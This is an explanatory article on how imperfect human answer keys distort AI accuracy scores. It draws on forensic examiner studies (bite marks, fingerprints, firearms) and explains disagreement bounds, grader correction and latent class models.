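# Judging AI systems against human experts whose error rates are unknown

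## Human baselines and the problem of untested expertise

A human baseline is a measured or assumed level of human performance with which people compare an AI system. Descriptions such as "near human", "expert-level" and "superhuman" depend on one. The comparison is informative only if somebody knows how good the humans are, and in many fields nobody does. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) found in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) that examiners had compared fingerprints for more than a century before researchers published a properly designed test of how often examiners are wrong.

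Suppose a machine compares photographs of bite marks with dental casts and gives the same answer as trained bite-mark examiners 95% of the time. This machine is hypothetical, and *Exploring the Advancements of Forensic Odontology*, a review of 116 studies of AI in forensic dentistry up to August 2025, found only one study about bite marks. But *Forensic Odontology in the Digital Era* proposes training neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to compare bite marks with known teeth more objectively than people do. A developer of such a network would want to report a score, and agreement with examiners is the easiest one to get.

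A bite-mark examiner first decides whether an injury is a human bite. If it is, the examiner compares the mark with a suspect's teeth and reports "exclude", "not exclude" (these teeth could have made the mark) or "inconclusive". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviewed more than 400 publications on bite-mark analysis. The draft report, *Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2022), concluded that the data support none of the practice's three premises: that the pattern of a person's front teeth is unique, that skin records it accurately, and that examiners can read that record accurately. Skin stretches, swells and heals. In one experiment on cadavers, no two marks made by the same set of teeth looked the same. NIST finalised the review in March 2023 with the same conclusions. A NIST-supported standards body then removed bite-mark comparison from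 its dental subcommittee's remit, according to *Is "Bitemark Analysis" Better than "Bitemark Comparisons"?* (2023), a post on a forensic science and law blog.

The American Academy of Forensic Sciences' *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video* complains of misused terms, broad generalisations and a lack of dental expertise among the reviewers. NIST had drawn on a 2019 workshop that included practitioners, and in any case only tests on bite marks whose makers are known could supply the missing support. PCAST found few such tests, and their results were discouraging. In one, ten board-certified examiners wrongly linked teeth to a mark about one time in six, even though the task was easier than casework because the true source was nearly always among the options.

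The 95% figure is hard to interpret because the examiners do not agree with each other that often. In a study that Sauerwein and colleagues describe, 39 analysts looked at photographs of 100 injuries and judged whether there was enough evidence to go on, whether the injury was a human bite, and whether it showed distinct arches and tooth marks. They reached 90% agreement across the three questions in only 8% of cases. The developer would therefore have to choose one examiner or a panel's consensus as the reference, and the score would measure how well the machine predicts that reference. A high score means the machine is about as accurate as the panel, whether the panel is nearly always right or no better than a coin toss. The remaining 5% of cases do not show which is true, since they could be the machine's mistakes or its corrections of the panel's mistakes.

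### Three roles for people in an evaluation

"Matches human experts" can describe quite different studies, depending on what the humans were there to do.

People are comparators when they do the same task as the machine and researchers score both against the truth. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put the same 960 questions about images to people and to 20 AI models, and scored everyone against the correct answers supplied with the questions. Thirteen models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Even a measured baseline therefore depends on the test conditions. About half of the 101 benchmark reports that the team audited gave no human baseline.

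Some evaluations use human judgements as the answer key, which medicine usually calls the reference standard. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), a study of AI systems that write software, three experts checked whether each system's output met its requirements. They then spent an estimated 28.5 hours between them debating their disagreements, and their consensus became the final result. This may be sensible, but because the consensus is treated as correct, the evaluation can't reveal errors in it.

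In the *HumanVQA* data, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong even with unlimited viewing time. Those answers count in the model's favour when it is compared with people, but they would have counted as errors if the majority vote had been the answer key.

People also supply training labels, the answers attached to the examples a machine learns from. If examiners sort a thousand photographs into human bites and animal bites, a network trained on those labels learns to sort as they do, including their systematic errors. If examiners also supply the answers used to test the network, a score of 95% shows only how closely it imitates them.

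Better reporting helps with part of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the machine's. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, treats a sound human comparator as necessary but not sufficient for interpreting a capability claim. Both concern how people did on the test, not how often they err in their ordinary work, which must be measured separately and is usually harder to measure.

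### Truth, error and agreement

Ground truth is the actual state of affairs, established independently of the people and machines under test. For a bite mark, it is whose teeth made the mark, which a researcher can know by making the mark with known teeth. Verdicts are a poor substitute. In a 2001 study that PCAST reviewed, examiners matched four bite marks to dental models, and for three of the marks the researchers presumed that the convicted defendants were the biters. If bite-mark testimony helped to convict them, the study was partly scoring examiners against their own profession's earlier conclusions. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) reprints a judge's caricature of this reasoning, in which a forensic witness claims an error rate of zero because every trial he testified in ended in a conviction.

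A false positive occurs when an examiner declares a match, or a condition, that is not there, and a false negative occurs when the examiner misses one that is. The false positive rate is the share of non-matching pairs that an examiner calls matches, and sensitivity is the share of matching pairs that the examiner calls matches. A juror cannot work out from these two rates alone how likely a particular declared match is to be wrong, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of cases in which a match is present.

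Suppose an examiner has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Among 1,000 pairs, half of which truly match, she declares 450 correct matches and 25 false ones, so about one declared match in 19 is wrong. If only 100 of the 1,000 pairs truly match, she declares 90 correct matches and 45 false ones, so one in three is wrong even though her skill hasn't changed. People who know the field confuse the false positive rate with the share of declared matches that are wrong. The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022) defines the false positive rate as the second quantity, although the study had measured errors as a share of non-matching pairs.

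Repeatability means that the same examiner gives the same answer to the same evidence on another occasion, and reproducibility means that different examiners give the same answer. Bite-mark analysis has trouble with both. In a 2016 study, British forensic dentists disagreed with one another about whether injuries were bites, and with their own earlier answers when they looked again eight weeks later. A method is valid for a purpose when tests have shown that its answers are repeatable, reproducible and also correct, often enough for that purpose.

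Examiners can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose three examiners judge 100 bite marks, 50 made by a suspect and 50 by other people. All three learned to declare a match whenever a mark shows a gap like the one between the suspect's front teeth. The gap appears in all 50 of the suspect's marks and in 20 of the others, so each examiner declares the same 70 matches and would declare them again next month. Repeatability and reproducibility are perfect, but 20 of the 70 matches are false, and the false positive rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Adding a fourth examiner who learned the same rule would not improve accuracy, and the examiners could not discover the error by comparing their answers.

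A 1984 paper put the chance that two bite marks would share the same 12 measurements at less than one in six trillion, on the untested assumption that the measurements vary independently. Researchers later compared 344 real dental casts and found 32 five-tooth matches. Under the theoretical model, the chance of finding even one was less than one in a million.

### How examiners and witnesses decide

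A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, the often smudged or partial impression from a crime scene, with a clean print from a known person. The examiner usually checks whether the latent print has enough detail to use, compares the ridge features of the two prints, and evaluates whether they are similar enough. The answer is identification, exclusion or inconclusive, which means that the evidence supports neither of the others. A second examiner may then verify the answer, in many laboratories already knowing what the first one concluded. Software can search a database for candidates, but a person decides, and the threshold varies. Some examiners look for eight or twelve shared features, while others use no number. Firearms examiners compare the scratches that a gun's barrel leaves on bullets, using a bullet from the scene and test shots from the suspect gun. If features fixed by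 the gun's design differ, the examiner rules the gun out. If they agree, the examiner compares the finer scratches under a microscope. The examiners' professional association allows them to declare a common origin when the marks are in "sufficient agreement", which it defines as the examiner being convinced that a different origin is extremely unlikely. PCAST called this definition circular.

In a police lineup, the witness's memory takes the place of the latent print. Police put one suspect among several fillers, people they know are innocent and who resemble the suspect. Most US departments now use photographs instead of live lineups, according to Time. The witness sees the faces all together or one at a time, may pick someone or no one, and may then say how confident they are in the choice. Wells, Small and colleagues, in a review of lineup research, recommended that the officer in charge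 should not know which person is the suspect and should warn the witness that the culprit may be absent. Police know at once that a witness who picks a filler is wrong, but they can't tell whether a witness who picks the suspect is right, because the suspect's guilt is what they are trying to establish.

### The 2009 report and the two kinds of validity

In 2005, Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to study forensic science. The National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) found that research had not rigorously shown that any forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis could connect evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. The committee found more research on fingerprints than on bite marks, and a "notable dearth" of published studies establishing the validity of many methods.

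The committee found that for many methods nobody could say how often examiners are wrong. These methods are unvalidated, meaning that nobody has measured their accuracy under conditions like those in which people use them. The committee did not find that examiners are usually wrong, and some unvalidated practices may be excellent. But the public assumes that accuracy has already been measured. In *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, Koehler (2018) asked 322 Americans eligible for jury service whether decades of scientific tests provide a reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods used in US courts, and more than four in five said yes.

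PCAST divided the evidence it required into two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if empirical studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended use. If the method depends on an examiner's judgement, PCAST accepts only black-box studies, which give many examiners samples with known answers and score their conclusions, however they reached them. Validity as applied concerns the use of the method in a particular case. Testing must have shown that the examiner can use the method reliably, and the examiner must actually have done so and must not claim more certainty than the studies support.

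DNA analysis of samples from a single person shows why a method needs both foundational validity and validity as applied. The method is foundationally valid, and the chance that two people share a profile is tiny, but a laboratory that mixes up its samples will still report the wrong person. Bite-mark analysis lacks foundational validity, and neither care in the individual case nor the examiner's seniority can make up for that. Albright and colleagues remark that experienced psychics may be no more accurate than inexperienced ones. Prosecutors and forensic organisations rejected PCAST's demands as too narrow, but the distinction itself applies readily to AI, since a system may have done well in published tests and still fail on the kind of case in front of it.

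One claim is that comparing an AI system with untested experts understates its reliability. Examiners vary, and irrelevant facts about a case can sway them, so a consistent program might avoid many of their errors. If the answer key came from the examiners' judgements, each error the program avoided would be scored as a mistake. PCAST expected automated fingerprint comparison to lower error rates and to let researchers estimate those rates from millions of comparisons. The rival claim is that the comparison overstates reliability. A program that learned from experts may repeat their mistakes, which the answer key would then score as correct, and calling the program "expert-level" would imply a reliability that the experts never had to demonstrate in a test. The bite-mark machine's 95% is compatible with either claim. To choose between them, someone would have to find the cases that the examiners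 got wrong and check the machine's answers on those.

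## What the arithmetic shows when the human reference makes mistakes

A human answer key can make an AI look better or worse than it is, depending on how many of the human's mistakes the AI repeats. For yes/no tasks the relation is exact. Let a be the AI's error rate, h the human's error rate, and b the share of cases in which both are wrong, all measured against the ground truth. An evaluator who has only the human's answers knows none of these numbers, but can observe d, the share of cases in which the AI and the human disagree, and will usually report 1 − d as the AI's accuracy.

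When a question has only two possible answers, two wrong answers to it are the same answer. The AI and the human therefore agree when both are right and when both are wrong, and they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The AI alone is wrong in a − b of the cases, and the human alone in h − b. Adding the two gives

d = a + h − 2b

The AI looks worse than it is when d is larger than a, which happens when h is larger than 2b. So the comparison understates the AI's accuracy if the AI repeats fewer than half of the human's errors, overstates it if the AI repeats more than half, and gives the correct score at exactly half.

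Suppose an expert is 80% accurate and an AI is 95% accurate, and their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the expert is. In 100 cases, the expert makes 20 errors and the AI repeats one of them (5% of 20). The two disagree in 23 cases, 19 where only the expert is wrong and 4 where only the AI is wrong, so the AI appears to be 77% accurate when judged against the expert. A second AI that copies the expert exactly appears perfect but is 80% accurate, so an evaluator who relied on these scores would choose the less accurate AI.

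| AI scored against an expert who is 80% accurate | True accuracy | Expert errors repeated | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 0 of 20 | 80% |
| Errors independent of the expert's | 95% | 1 of 20 | 77% |
| Wrong only where the expert is wrong | 95% | 5 of 20 | 85% |
| Repeats half the expert's errors and makes 10 others | 80% | 10 of 20 | 80% |
| Copies the expert | 80% | 20 of 20 | 100% |

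If an AI errs less than half as often as the expert, it can't repeat half of the expert's errors, so this kind of comparison always understates its accuracy. The comparison can overstate the AI's accuracy only if its error rate is more than half the expert's.

Adding human comparators doesn't help if the same expert supplies the answer key. Suppose a colleague with the same training is also 80% accurate and shares 15 of the expert's 20 errors. The colleague disagrees with the key in 10 cases and scores 90%, while the 95% accurate AI still scores 77%. A reader would conclude that the AI performs much worse than the colleague, although it makes a quarter as many mistakes as either human.

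Statisticians have known about the downward bias since at least 1980, when Hui and Walter pointed out in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that a computer's diagnostic errors look more frequent than they are if the evaluator takes a physician's diagnosis as correct. That holds if the computer's and physician's errors are independent. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) warn in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that an imperfect reference can raise or lower a test's measured accuracy, depending on whether the two tend to err in the same direction on the same patients. Training on experts' labels is an obvious reason for an AI to share their errors, and a smudged print or a blurred scan can mislead anyone. But an AI that is 85% accurate would be overrated only if more than 10 of its 15 errors per 100 cases were among the expert's 20.

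### How far the true error rate can lie from the score

Rearranging the formula gives a = d − h + 2b. The evaluator knows d and may have some idea of h, but b is unknown. Since b can't be negative, a is at least d − h. The cases in which both are wrong are all among the human's errors, so b is at most h, and a is therefore at most d + h. They are also all among the AI's errors, so b is at most a, and putting that limit into the formula shows that a is at least h − d. Together these limits give

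|d − h| ≤ a ≤ d + h

Suppose an AI disagrees with the human in 10% of cases. If the human is never wrong, the AI's error rate is 10%. If the human is wrong 10% of the time, the AI's error rate can be anything from 0 to 20%. It is 0 if the AI is always right and every disagreement is a human mistake, and 20% if the AI repeats all the human's mistakes and adds as many of its own. If the human is wrong 20% of the time, the range is 10% to 30%. An evaluator who knows only that the human's error rate is between 0 and 20% can conclude only that the AI's is between 0 and 30%.

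Close agreement with a poor reference guarantees that the AI makes errors. Suppose the panel that judged the hypothetical bite-mark machine is wrong in one case in six. Ten certified examiners wrongly linked teeth to a mark roughly that often in a test that PCAST reviewed. In 100 cases, the panel makes about 17 errors. The machine agrees with the panel in 95 of those cases and differs in only 5, so it must repeat at least 12 of the panel's errors. Its error rate therefore lies between about 12% and 22%, which means it cannot be 95% accurate.

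An evaluator who can establish the truth in a few cases might start with the disagreements, which are enough to determine which of the two has the lower error rate. The human alone is wrong in h − b of all cases and the AI alone in a − b, and the difference between those shares is h − a. If the two disagree in 10% of cases and the AI is right in 70% of them, the human's error rate is four percentage points higher than the AI's. But the rates could be 7% and 3%, or 27% and 23%, because the errors they share are all in cases where they agree. To estimate those errors, the evaluator also has to check a sample of the agreements.

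The overall agreement rate can also stay the same while the cases on which the AI and the experts agree change. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, compared an AI's yes/no decisions at 1,144 points on breast-cancer slides with those of five human readers, who had worked both with and without suggestions from a different algorithm. The AI agreed with the readers 54.7% of the time under both conditions. But almost a fifth of the reader-point pairs switched between agreement and disagreement from one condition to the other, in nearly equal numbers each way.

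Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, tried to show from agreement alone, without knowing any of the true answers, that an AI is more accurate than people. They needed a minimum for the AI's accuracy and a maximum for the people's. The maximum comes from how often people agree. Suppose two people are each right with probability p, and one being right never makes the other less likely to be right. Both are then right in at least p² of cases, and whenever both are right they agree. If they agree in 81% of cases, neither can be more than 90% accurate. This limit doesn't help when people nearly always agree, as with the three examiners who had all learned the same bad rule.

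The AI's rate of agreement with the human labels is a valid minimum for its accuracy if, on the cases the humans get wrong, the AI gives the right answer more often than it repeats their wrong one. For yes/no questions, this is the half-of-errors condition. Stated this way, the condition also covers questions with more than two possible answers, where the AI and the human can give different wrong answers. Xu and colleagues checked it on 100 generated images, asking ten online workers to name the most common colour or shape. The AI models were right every time the human labels for colour were wrong, but when the labels for shape were wrong, the weaker model was right only 58% of the time.

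Xu and colleagues then turned to a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average annotator could be at most 90.4% accurate, and one language model agreed with the annotators' labels 91.9% of the time, so they classed it as superhuman. But there are no independent true answers for that test, so nobody can check whether the condition holds there. A model that learned from human labels may well repeat human errors. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers where possible.

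### When people grade the AI's answers

In many evaluations the human sees the AI's answer and marks it right or wrong instead of answering the question independently. Two numbers describe such a grader. The hit rate, s, is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. If the AI's true accuracy is t, the share of answers that the grader accepts is

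observed = s × t + f × (1 − t)

and solving for t gives

true accuracy = (observed − f) / (s − f)

A grader with s = 0.95 and f = 0.20 rejects one correct answer in 20 and accepts one wrong answer in five. An AI that is 90% accurate scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 87.5%, and one that is 50% accurate scores 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 57.5%. The grader understates the better system's accuracy and overstates the other's, which shrinks the 40-point gap between them to 30 points. An AI that is always right scores 95% with this grader, and one that is always wrong scores 20%. The score matches the AI's true accuracy only when that accuracy is 80%.

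*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to AI systems that grade other AI systems, and traces it to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Dividing by s − f increases any uncertainty in the observed score. An error of three points in the observed score becomes four points in the corrected score when s − f = 0.75, and twelve points when s − f = 0.25. If a grader accepts everything, s = f = 1, so s − f is zero and the correction is impossible, even though such a grader is right 90% of the time about an AI that is right 90% of the time.

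Correcting for a grader's errors can therefore take more human checking than doing without the grader. Choi and colleagues looked at 56 pairings of an AI judge with an AI system on a multiple-choice benchmark. They found only six in which measuring the judge's error rates would have taken fewer human-checked answers than simply checking a random sample of the system's answers. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but correcting for its errors would have taken about four times as many human-checked answers as the direct check to reach the same precision.

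An evaluator may know only limits on s and f. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) gives a range of 84.4% to 92.1% for the AI's true accuracy when the hit rate s is at least 0.95, the false-alarm rate f is at most 0.20, and the grader accepts 87.5% of the answers. This range is wide, but much narrower than the ranges from agreement alone, because somebody has tested the grader.

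The correction also assumes that s and f are right for the answers being graded. Shared errors can violate this assumption, since a grader who has the same misconception as the AI will accept the wrong answers that result from it. Suppose a test on other material put the grader's false-alarm rate at 0.20, but this AI's wrong answers are so plausible that the grader accepts half of them. If the AI is 60% accurate, the grader accepts 77% of its answers, and the "corrected" accuracy is 76%. A grader's error rates need to be measured on answers like the ones this AI gives.

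### Estimating error rates without an answer key

If several people judge the same cases, an analyst can sometimes estimate how often each of them is wrong without knowing any of the true answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to do this for errors in patient records. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) applies the method to AI raters and sets out the steps. The analyst starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates, separately for each true answer. The analyst then improves the guess by giving the more reliable raters more weight, re-estimates the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

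A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose three raters make independent errors and each is as accurate on "yes" cases as on "no" cases. Define a rater's margin as twice the accuracy minus one, so that a perfect rater has a margin of 1 and a coin-tosser has a margin of 0. For any two such raters, twice their rate of agreement minus one equals the product of their margins. If the raters agree in 74%, 66% and 62% of cases, the products are:

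- 0.48 for raters A and B
- 0.32 for raters A and C
- 0.24 for raters B and C

Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's margin, 0.64. A's margin is therefore 0.8, and A is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C, and none of this required looking up the true answers.

Dawid and Skene's method belongs to a family called latent class models. The "latent class" is the hidden true state, and the model describes how likely each pattern of answers is, given that state. Write π for the base rate, S for each rater's sensitivity and C for each rater's specificity, which is the share of true "no" cases that the rater gets right. The probability that three raters answer yes, yes and no is then

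π × S₁ × S₂ × (1 − S₃) + (1 − π) × (1 − C₁) × (1 − C₂) × C₃

Multiplying the terms this way is valid only if the raters' errors are independent given the true state. In *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, Menten and Lesaffre (2015) add that all the tests must detect the same underlying condition. The analyst must also assume that the raters do better than chance, because reversing the meaning of "yes" and "no" throughout would fit the data equally well.

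Two raters' answers don't provide enough information to estimate their error rates. The answers form a four-cell table with three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the base rate and two error rates for each rater. Hui and Walter solved this problem for diagnostic tests by applying two tests to two populations with different base rates. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are six independent numbers and six unknowns. The difference in base rates helps because when the tests disagree, the positive result is usually a false alarm if almost nobody in the population has the disease, and the negative result is usually a miss if most people have it.

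Hui and Walter's example used two tuberculosis skin tests, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, on 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They calculated base rates of 2.7% and 71.7%, and estimated that Mantoux missed 3.4% of infected people and Tine 3.1%. Laboratory cultures had proved the disease in 362 patients, of whom Mantoux had missed 3.0% and Tine 3.3%. These figures agree well with the estimates, but the cultures couldn't check the false positive rates. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is less plausible for two skin tests that look for the same reaction.

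### What shared errors do to these estimates

The three examiners all declare a match whenever they see a gap between the teeth, so they agree on every case. All three products of margins are 1, so the calculation puts each examiner's accuracy at 100%, although each is wrong in 20 cases out of 100.

Errors that experts only partly share can be just as misleading. Suppose two experts are each 80% accurate and are both wrong in 15% of cases, so they agree in 90%. An AI is 95% accurate and its errors are independent of theirs, so it agrees with each of them in 77% of cases. An analyst who assumes that all three make independent errors will calculate that the experts are 95% accurate and the AI is 80% accurate, nearly the reverse of their true accuracies. The analyst could not detect this mistake from the data, because three independent raters with the calculated accuracies would produce the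 same rates of agreement.

*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the full formulas for three tests and concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, gives an example from real data, in which 666 people took three hearing tests and their true condition was known from a better test. A latent class model put the hearing tests' false positive rates at 13%, 13% and 31%, but the true rates were 40%, 36% and 54%.

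In another of Spencer's examples, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about their worst grades, using three differently worded questions. The latent class model estimated that two of the questions missed only 1% to 2% of the graduates who had received a D or an F. University records showed that these questions had missed about a quarter of those graduates. Someone who conceals or forgets a bad grade on one question is likely to do so on the next, and the model treats consistent answers as evidence of accuracy.

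Spencer explains why the model tends to underestimate error rates. The model fits whatever hidden division of the cases best accounts for the pattern of answers, which may not be the division the analyst cares about. The three survey questions, for example, may have divided people by whether they would admit to a bad grade. Under fairly general conditions, the estimated error rates can't be higher than the true ones and will often be lower.

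The same problem arises in criminal trials, where the truth is rarely known. Gastwirth and Sinclair applied Hui and Walter's method to 411 burglary and car theft trials in which researchers had recorded the jury's verdict and the judge's view. According to Spencer, they estimated that judges wrongly convict 0% of innocent defendants, but the standard error was 40 percentage points, so the estimate is of little use. The method also assumes that judge and jury err independently, although both had heard the same witnesses. If a confident but mistaken eyewitness persuades both, the method cannot detect the error.

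*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that wrongly assuming independence still gives much better estimates than treating an imperfect test as perfect. In the example of the two experts and the AI, the gain is small. Assuming independence gives the AI 80%, compared with 77% when one expert is the answer key. Analysts can also build shared errors into the model, but *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that they need to know which tests are dependent, ideally from understanding how the tests work. For a panel of examiners from the same training programme, the safest guess is that all the examiners are dependent.

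More raters won't help if they make the same mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined the common practice of asking a language model the same question several times, and found that the repeated answers were strongly correlated for every model and prompt it examined. With such correlation, a standard latent class model gives biased and overconfident results. More generally, Chen and colleagues proved that if raters' errors may depend on one another in any way, their answers are consistent with any proportion of true "yes" cases from 0 to 100%, because the raters might all be responding to something unrelated to the truth. To narrow the range, the analyst needs outside evidence of how accurate the raters are.

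### Answer keys from divided experts

Disagreement among experts causes a different problem. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that an uncertain answer key can make an expert and a random labeller look alike. They consider keys set by majority vote, and assume that another expert will side with the majority as often as the voters did. If three of five voters chose the majority answer, a new expert should match it 60% of the time, while someone who answers yes/no questions by tossing a coin matches it 50% of the time. If nine of ten voters agree, the expert's expected score rises to 90%, and the coin-tosser's remains 50%.

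If the errors are independent, b is a × h, and the disagreement formula becomes d = a + h − 2ah. If the key is no better than a coin toss, h and d are both one half, whatever the AI's error rate is. If the key is wrong in 40% of cases, a perfect AI scores 60% and a random one scores 50%. Luck can easily hide that ten-point difference in a test of 100 cases.

Elangovan and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the answer key, and the researchers scored three other radiologists and several AI models against it. When all five agreed, the other three radiologists' answers matched the key 95% of the time. When the five split three to two, the answers matched it 63% of the time, close to the 60% that the coin-toss model predicts.

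The most striking example is the diagnosis of an enlarged heart, measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of a reader's positive findings that are in the key with the share of the key's positive findings that the reader made. Gemini 3 scored 0.66 and the radiologists 0.68 over all the X-rays, but Gemini 3 scored 0.35 and the radiologists 0.70 on those where the panel was unanimous. However, the unanimous group contained only about six positive cases, and the gap in plain accuracy was seven points there, compared with six overall. The evidence on spotting medical devices such as tubes is stronger, because the panel was unanimous on 345 X-rays and nearly half of them were positive. The radiologists were 26 points more accurate than Gemini 3 on those X-rays, 13 points more accurate where the panel had split four to one, and only five points more accurate on the 50 X-rays where it had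 split three to two.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement among the experts, and giving more weight to the cases on which agreement is high. This is a sensible way to reduce the effect of noise in the answer key, but it requires several independent opinions on each case, which many evaluations don't collect. It also doesn't protect against errors that the experts share. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that vote entropy, a standard measure of disagreement on a panel, is zero whenever the panel is unanimous, even if it is wrong. If all five radiologists on a panel missed the same tumour, an AI that found it would be marked wrong on a unanimous case, where the answer key looks most trustworthy.

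## Tests of forensic examiners on samples with known answers

In a black-box study, the researchers know which samples match, so they can find errors that a panel of experts would share. Several large studies have tested fingerprint and firearms examiners this way, and most report that examiners declare a match in about 1% or less of comparisons between samples that don't match. A developer could use that figure as the human baseline for a program that compares prints or bullets, but the figure depends on how the researchers scored inconclusive answers and on which examiners and samples they tested.

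### Fingerprints

The first large fingerprint study, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), was a joint project of the FBI and Noblis, a non-profit research company. The researchers collected latent prints from 21 people and made 520 matching and 224 non-matching pairs. To make the non-matching pairs difficult, they searched an FBI database covering more than 58 million people for similar prints from other people. Each of 169 examiners then judged about 100 pairs on a computer.

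The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching pairs, a false positive rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching pairs. Both figures leave out latent prints that the examiner thought too poor to support an identification. Five examiners made all six false identifications, but 85% made at least one false exclusion. When asked, 65% said they knew of no wrong exclusion they had made since their training. Examiners seldom find out in casework that an exclusion was wrong, so they can work for years without learning how often they make this mistake.

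In the 2011 study, no two examiners made the same false identification, which suggests that a second examiner who didn't know the first one's answer would have caught these errors. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 of the examiners about seven months later on pairs they had already judged, without telling them the pairs were repeats. The examiners repeated about 90% of their identifications and exclusions. In this and a smaller retest, they repeated none of four false identifications but 30% of their false exclusions. Examiners in the 2011 study also wrongly excluded the same pairs more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Many of the pairs that caused the most trouble contained prints distorted in ways that made the ridges seem to flow differently.

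The Miami-Dade police department ran another large test, reported in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014). In it, 109 examiners compared 80 latent prints with the finger and palm prints of known people, three people at a time. Their false negative rate was the same as in the FBI–Noblis study, 7.5%, but their false positive rate was much higher, at 3.0% (42 false identifications). Many of these looked like clerical mistakes, although the researchers couldn't be certain, and a clerical mistake can still incriminate the wrong person if nobody notices it. The researchers sent 17 of the 42 to other examiners for verification, and none of those examiners agreed with the identification. Verification was less reliable when the researchers showed examiners two earlier conclusions and asked for a third opinion. In that condition,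 examiners failed to catch at least one false identification.

The FBI's current database is larger and better at finding similar prints, so it could increase the risk that an examiner will identify the wrong person. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) tested 156 examiners on pairs that came from searches of this database. The researchers assigned each examiner 20 matching and 80 non-matching pairs, and received 14,224 responses:

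| Examiner's answer | Matching pairs | Non-matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Latent print not usable | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The researchers found no evidence that false identifications had become more common. The false exclusion rate was 4.2%, compared with 7.5% in 2011, but part of the difference comes from including unusable prints in the denominator. Without them, the rate is 5.0%.

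One participant made most of the false identifications. If that person had not volunteered, the study's false positive rate would have been less than half as high. Other examiners repeated 15% of the false exclusions but none of the false identifications.

### Firearms

Firearms examiners compare the marks a gun leaves on bullets and on cartridge cases, the metal casings that hold the bullet and powder. Many early studies used a closed-set design, in which every bullet or cartridge case had a match in the set, so an examiner could succeed by picking the closest one. This is easier than casework, where the police may not have found the gun that fired the bullet. *Planning, design and logistics of a decision analysis study* (Monson, Smith and Bajic, 2022) lists nine closed-set studies, with reported error rates between zero and 0.4%.

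The Ames Laboratory, a US government research centre, avoided this design in a 2014 study of 218 examiners. The examiners wrongly matched 1.0% of pairs of cartridge cases from different guns and wrongly eliminated (the firearms examiners' term for excluded) 0.4% of pairs from the same gun. But Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, point out that the examiners correctly eliminated only 65% of the pairs from different guns and called another 34% inconclusive.

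The FBI and Ames then ran a larger and deliberately harder study. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports 8,640 comparisons by 173 examiners, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases. Most of the guns had parts made one after another, and such parts can leave similar marks. The researchers used steel cartridge cases and steel-jacketed bullets because steel takes marks less well than softer metals. They estimated a false positive rate of 0.7% and a false negative rate of 2.9% for bullets, and rates of 0.9% and 1.9% for cartridge cases.

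Ten of the 173 examiners made all 20 of the false identifications of bullets. One of them wrongly matched 4 of 18 non-matching sets, or 22%. The other 163 examiners made none, but this is weak evidence that any one of them has a low error rate, because the average examiner judged only about 16 non-matching sets. An examiner who wrongly matches 2% of such sets would have a 72% chance of making no false identifications in 16 sets.

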